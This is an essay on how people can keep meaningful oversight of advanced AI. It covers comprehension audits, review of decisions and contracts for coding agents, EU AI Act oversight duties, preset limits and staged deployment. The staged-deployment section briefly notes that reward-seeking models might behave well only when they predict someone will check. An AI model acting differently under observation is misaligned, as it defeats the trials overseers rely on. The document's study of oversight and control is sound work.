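Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a minimum level of understanding below which oversight becomes empty. Organisations would regularly test whether people remain above it by asking what they can explain without AI. Bodkin and colleagues adopt this principle but say it needs a procedure and consequences before AI laboratories can apply it.

One proposal is a *comprehension audit*. Independent auditors choose a piece of research or engineering, study it, and call a meeting at short notice with the people responsible. Those people must explain how it works and why they built it that way, without using AI to analyse it or answer for them. At least one person must understand each important part. If the team fails, any release that depends on the work must wait until the team corrects the problem. Repeated failures bring wider restrictions.

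In a fictional example that Claude drafted for the paper, a team has built a system that runs many training experiments and automatically selects the best model. The team leader explains the design well and says that the system excludes experiments that stop early. When the auditors ask to see where this happens, another engineer finds that the code instead replaces the missing scores with the median from completed experiments. The system could therefore select a model from a failed experiment, and nobody knows whether it has. The team fails the audit, although its tests had passed and someone had reviewed every pull request.

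Auditors don't need to examine everything to detect a widespread problem. If a share q of projects would fail and the auditors choose n at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 25% of projects contain a failure, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If 5% do, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. But if only one project in 1,000 contains a dangerous misunderstanding, 17 random audits will find one less than 2% of the time, so auditors also need other signs of where to look.

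An audit tests whether contributors understand their work, not whether the work is correct. In the paper's other fictional example, an engineer passes despite a flawed analysis because she can explain what she did and recognises the flaw when the auditors question her. Audits can stop the release of work that is too difficult for people to understand, but they can't help people understand it, so a laboratory that took audits seriously might have to give up some of the speed that automation provides. However, contributors don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers in general can't yet do that.

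No laboratory has tried these audits. The closest evidence that Bodkin and colleagues cite is a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more and showed less automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with 22 audits, which they estimate would take auditors about 1,000 hours and laboratory staff about 150, not counting the initial training.

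## What people contribute when they cannot judge the output

A comprehension audit can stop work that nobody understands, but many organisations will want to use such work anyway. Staff who can't judge an output can't improve it by catching errors, but they can still decide what they want, set rules for the work, answer for its consequences and limit the damage it can do. Some of these are supervision in a broader sense than oversight, but all of them matter to a company deciding whether to keep people involved.

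### Predicting a preference and settling it

Raters in the DeepMind experiment on factual accuracy could be wrong because the facts didn't depend on them, but preferences depend on the people who hold them. If a housing association asks an AI system whether to turn a courtyard into a garden or a car park, the system may have far more information than the residents about drainage, costs and traffic. But if no resident would want the car park even after learning all this, it isn't what the residents want. On this view, people are the source of information about human values, however capable AI becomes.

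People can be a poor source of guidance, though, because they contradict themselves and their answers change with the wording of a question or with what they have just read. An AI system might also be able to replace them by predicting their answers. A committee of residents is a physical system, so an AI might learn to predict its verdict on a car park accurately and use the prediction instead of calling a meeting. The prediction might even be harder to manipulate, since a developer who wants the car park can lobby a real committee.

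If an AI system settles local questions by predicting what residents would decide, residents still have to check its predictions, because only their own views can show whether it is right, and those views may change. If the system settles 500 small questions a year, residents could vote on 50 of them, chosen at random. They would disagree with the system about once if it predicts 98% of their decisions correctly, and about ten times if its accuracy has slipped to 80%. Voting this way catches errors without requiring technical skill, and residents can leave the other 450 questions to the system.

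That reply supports only occasional human input, but an argument based on people's authority to decide supports more. An opinion poll that predicts an election perfectly doesn't put anyone in office, because the law gives that power to voters. Similarly, residents may have a right to decide about their courtyard even if the system can predict their choice perfectly. This argument doesn't depend on the residents being hard to predict, so better predictions can't weaken it.

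However, the right to decide doesn't guarantee a good decision. Residents may vote for the car park because of a misleading leaflet. Someone who cares only about outcomes might prefer to follow a prediction of what residents would choose with better information. An AI system that writes the question, supplies the facts and lists the options could also steer the vote. Residents therefore need some information that doesn't come from the system.

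### Reviewing decisions instead of changes

Software companies face a version of this problem when agents make more changes than engineers can read. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, proposes that people review the decisions and contracts that changes must respect, instead of reviewing each change. A *contract* is a written agreement about what two parts of a program exchange, such as the name and unit of each piece of data. An automated process checks every change against these records. Gholinejad argues that human authority should not shrink as agents improve, because an agent may predict the effects of a decision better than any engineer and still not be entitled to make it.

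In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company decides not to store copies of a price on customers' devices. Months later, someone asks an agent to make the program faster, and the agent does so by storing those copies. The new code is fast and passes its tests, so an ordinary review would approve it. A check against the company's recorded decisions finds the conflict, and the company must either withdraw the change or replace the old decision. If the company made that decision because customers had seen outdated prices, a manager who can't read code can decide whether the extra speed is worth the risk of that happening again.

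Gholinejad uses a simple model to show why reading alone would fail. An agent makes r changes a day, and each relies on k recorded facts. Each fact has a probability s of being *stale*, meaning that its source has changed since someone last verified it. People read a share ρ of the changes and catch a change based on a stale fact with probability d. The number of such changes that get through each day is

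r × [1 − (1 − s)ᵏ] × (1 − ρd)

The table uses the paper's illustrative values of five facts per change, a 5% chance that each fact is stale, and readers who catch 80% of the affected changes. It also assumes that people can read 20 changes a day.

| Changes a day | Safeguard | Changes based on stale facts that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | People read all of them | 0.9 |
| 100 | People read 20 | 19.0 |
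| 100 | People read 20, and only 1% of facts are stale | 4.1 |
| 100 | An automated check covers all 100 and catches 90% of affected changes | 2.3 |

When the agent makes five times as many changes, 21 times as many affected changes get through. Some of these will do no harm, because a stale fact may still be true. The automated check has the best results in the table, but it can find only conflicts with the records.

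This becomes a serious problem when a contract omits something. Suppose one part of a program sends another a number that sets how long to wait for a reply. The contract defines the value as a number but doesn't specify the unit. An agent changes the unit from seconds to milliseconds, so 30 becomes 30,000, and updates its own tests to match. The other part still reads the value as seconds and waits for more than eight hours. The check would have flagged the change if the contract had specified seconds, but as written the contract allows either unit.

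The company would probably discover the omission when the program froze, and could add the missing clause. That may be acceptable for a program that someone can restart, but not for one that controls a dose of radiation. People who review contracts instead of outputs therefore still need to know enough about the work to notice what is missing from a contract. An AI system could help by listing ambiguous terms, but someone would have to decide what each term should mean.

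People would also have to trust the comparison between changes and records. In the first release of OSTEON, Gholinejad's software for this method, an AI agent makes that comparison. Gholinejad leaves open whether it would still find conflicts when a more capable agent argues persuasively for its change. The method also assumes that decisions are much rarer than changes. Even if they are, warnings about stale records may increase as quickly as changes do, and a person has to approve every update to the records.

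Gholinejad reports no measured benefit from the method. A survey of 452 popular code repositories found that written project information often doesn't match the code. In the median instruction file that named locations in its repository, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations didn't exist, depending on how Gholinejad counted. The survey doesn't show that these mismatches misled any agents. OSTEON's own development history contains no decision records, and Gholinejad did not apply the review checks to it. The proposal is a plausible way to preserve human authority, but nobody has yet shown that it works at the speeds it is meant for.

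### Answering for the result

A person may also be involved so that someone is answerable when a system does harm. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

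- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The last two are powers that a company could give to anyone, but using them well depends on the understanding that the others require. The article doesn't set a minimum detection rate. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it also requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

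The European Commission's *Article 26* page covers organisations that use high-risk AI systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk covered by the AI Act, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. They must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months.

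These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment. For AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the regulation are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

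Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. New copies of the same model are exempt too. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged without meeting Article 14. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Rules that require human oversight may do harm if overseers can't do what the rules expect. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that they make governments feel safe in adopting flawed systems while shifting blame to junior staff. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the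 commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the system's vendors more responsible than the officers, because they chose to use it.

Much of Green's evidence comes from older and often inaccurate tools, and Green leaves open how far better design could improve oversight. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out an overseer who could meet Article 14. But a more accurate system wouldn't solve the problem of blame. A caseworker who approves 1,000 decisions in a 40-hour week has 2.4 minutes for each, and if two are wrong, the caseworker may still have to answer for them.

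Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. This would hold the people who choose a system accountable for it. They wouldn't have to judge individual outputs, but they would need evidence about how often the outputs are right. Such evidence can exist for medical diagnoses but is hardly possible for a single thirty-year energy plan.

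Other critics focus on whether the law can make overseers competent. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act emphasises suppliers too much and does too little about design and context as causes of automation bias. It also describes how hard it is to enforce a requirement to make someone aware of a bias. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, object that current regulations assume people can oversee AI but provide no way to develop that ability. The 2026 amendment does little to answer them. It tells organisations to support their staff's knowledge of AI but does not require them to guarantee any individual's level of knowledge.

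McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says who the overseer is or how to enforce the requirement. Article 26 partly answers this by requiring the organisation using the system to choose a competent person and give them authority, but it doesn't explain how a regulator could tell whether that person is doing the job. In McClune's example, OpenAI used contractors to grade its models' answers, and several reportedly lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. An organisation can therefore name a responsible person without that person making the judgement.

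### Limits that work without judging each output

Some limits on an AI agent work even when nobody is watching, unlike a stop button, which helps only if someone knows when to press it. A company could let an agent pay only approved suppliers, up to $500 at a time and $5,000 a day. If the payment software enforces these rules, the agent can't pay out more than $5,000 in a day, whatever its reasoning. The manager who sets the cap needs to know how much the company can afford to lose, but doesn't need to understand how the agent makes decisions.

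Hospitals similarly limit infusion pumps to set ranges of dose and flow rate. Such limits have to cover every important route to harm. If the payment agent can also add suppliers to the approved list or sign contracts, the daily cap offers much less protection. Limits can also block useful actions, such as paying $8,000 for an urgent repair.

Manheim and Homewood argue that preset limits can replace human monitoring only if designers have formally described all the relevant systems and situations. Engineers can do this for a fuel injection pump, which acts too fast for anyone to supervise. They can't do it for a general-purpose agent with access to email, the internet and a company's files. This is a serious objection to relying on limits, because they become less reliable as systems become more general and the need for them grows.

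Even an incomplete set of limits can cap some losses. The company can also deny the agent any access whose risks it doesn't understand. But each restriction makes the agent less useful, so the company will be tempted to relax it after a few months without an accident.

Organisations can also favour actions they can undo. A bank may be able to reverse a fraudulent payment if someone notices in time, and a backup can restore a deleted database, but nobody can take back a secret once it is public. People therefore need to identify irreversible steps in advance and require approval for them. Noticing harm may be easier than judging the decision that caused it. An unpaid supplier will complain, even if nobody at the company understands why the AI agent paid someone else.

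Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation rates as a simple measure of supervision. If logs cover 90% of wrong payments, reviewers find half of those, and the bank recovers 80% of the ones they find, the company gets back 36% of all wrong payments. The company could raise this figure without understanding the agent any better, for example by asking suppliers to confirm each payment.

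In a *staged deployment*, an organisation releases a system to a few users and expands access only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a service with 100,000 customers starts with 1% of them. A fault that harms one customer in 500 would harm about two people in the first stage, instead of 200 in a full release. But a fault that harms one in 50,000 has only about a 2% chance of appearing in the first stage. Staged deployment therefore tends to reveal frequent and immediate harms but often misses rare or delayed ones.

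A trial is a reliable guide to later safety only if the early users resemble the later ones. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on a passenger who can take over in heavy rain. The plan fails if parents start sending their children to school alone in the car. A trial can also mislead if the system behaves well only when it predicts that someone will check, as reward-seeking models might. Someone still has to understand what made the early stage safe and whether those conditions will last.

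### Whether people will keep directing AI

These contributions matter only as long as people can and do direct AI systems. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep directing these systems and to spend a growing share of their work controlling them. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both transformed society.

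One of their reasons is that adoption is slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a technology from turning it into products and from getting people to use them. A model can do well on tests without being useful as a product. If organisations take years to adapt, they have time to learn which decisions to delegate and what limits to set. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI with methods like those in the previous section, without first understanding or outthinking it.

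Their essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The recent tie between professional forecasters and bots fits that prediction, but the bots caught up so quickly that it may not hold for long.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens doubts that slow adoption makes AI normal, arguing that a transformation can be gradual and still differ in kind from earlier ones. The essay also calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as merely a new tool, particularly one that people can control without technical breakthroughs. However, oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, for different reasons.

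Human direction could also become nominal even if AI never escapes control. The post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives handing most or all big company decisions to AI. If that account is fair, the two sides disagree partly about what counts as directing. An executive who can switch the system off is still formally in charge, but if she accepts every recommendation because she has no basis for refusing, the company would act the same way without her.

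Competition could push companies to defer to AI systems. When a system is usually right, managers who overrule it will often be wrong, and their company may lose business to one whose managers defer. Each decision to defer could be sensible, yet together they could leave people with little practice in deciding and little knowledge of the business. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, companies also have a reason to keep control, because they lose money when badly controlled systems make expensive mistakes. That incentive is weaker when the harm falls on someone else or appears only years later.

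Experience at the AI laboratories partly supports each side. Claude came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research work within months, much faster than most technologies spread, but people still supervise that work. The laboratories build these systems and know them best, so other employers may adopt them more slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, in September 2025 and are expanding the original essay into a book. Neither is a sign that they have abandoned their view, but judging by the interview, that view seems to allow much more delegation than the word "normal" implies.

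Organisations could look for signs that people are coming to direct the system in name only. Gholinejad argues that a review step that never refuses anything is not a filter, and recommends recording what reviewers reject. Frequent refusals don't prove that people are directing well, though. Green cites evidence that American judges often override a risk assessment tool's advice to release defendants, which leads to more detention. A better test is whether the system works towards a goal that people chose against its advice. If a board decides to keep a factory open for the sake of the town, and the system then finds the cheapest way to run it, the board is still directing the company even if none of its members could have drawn up the plan.
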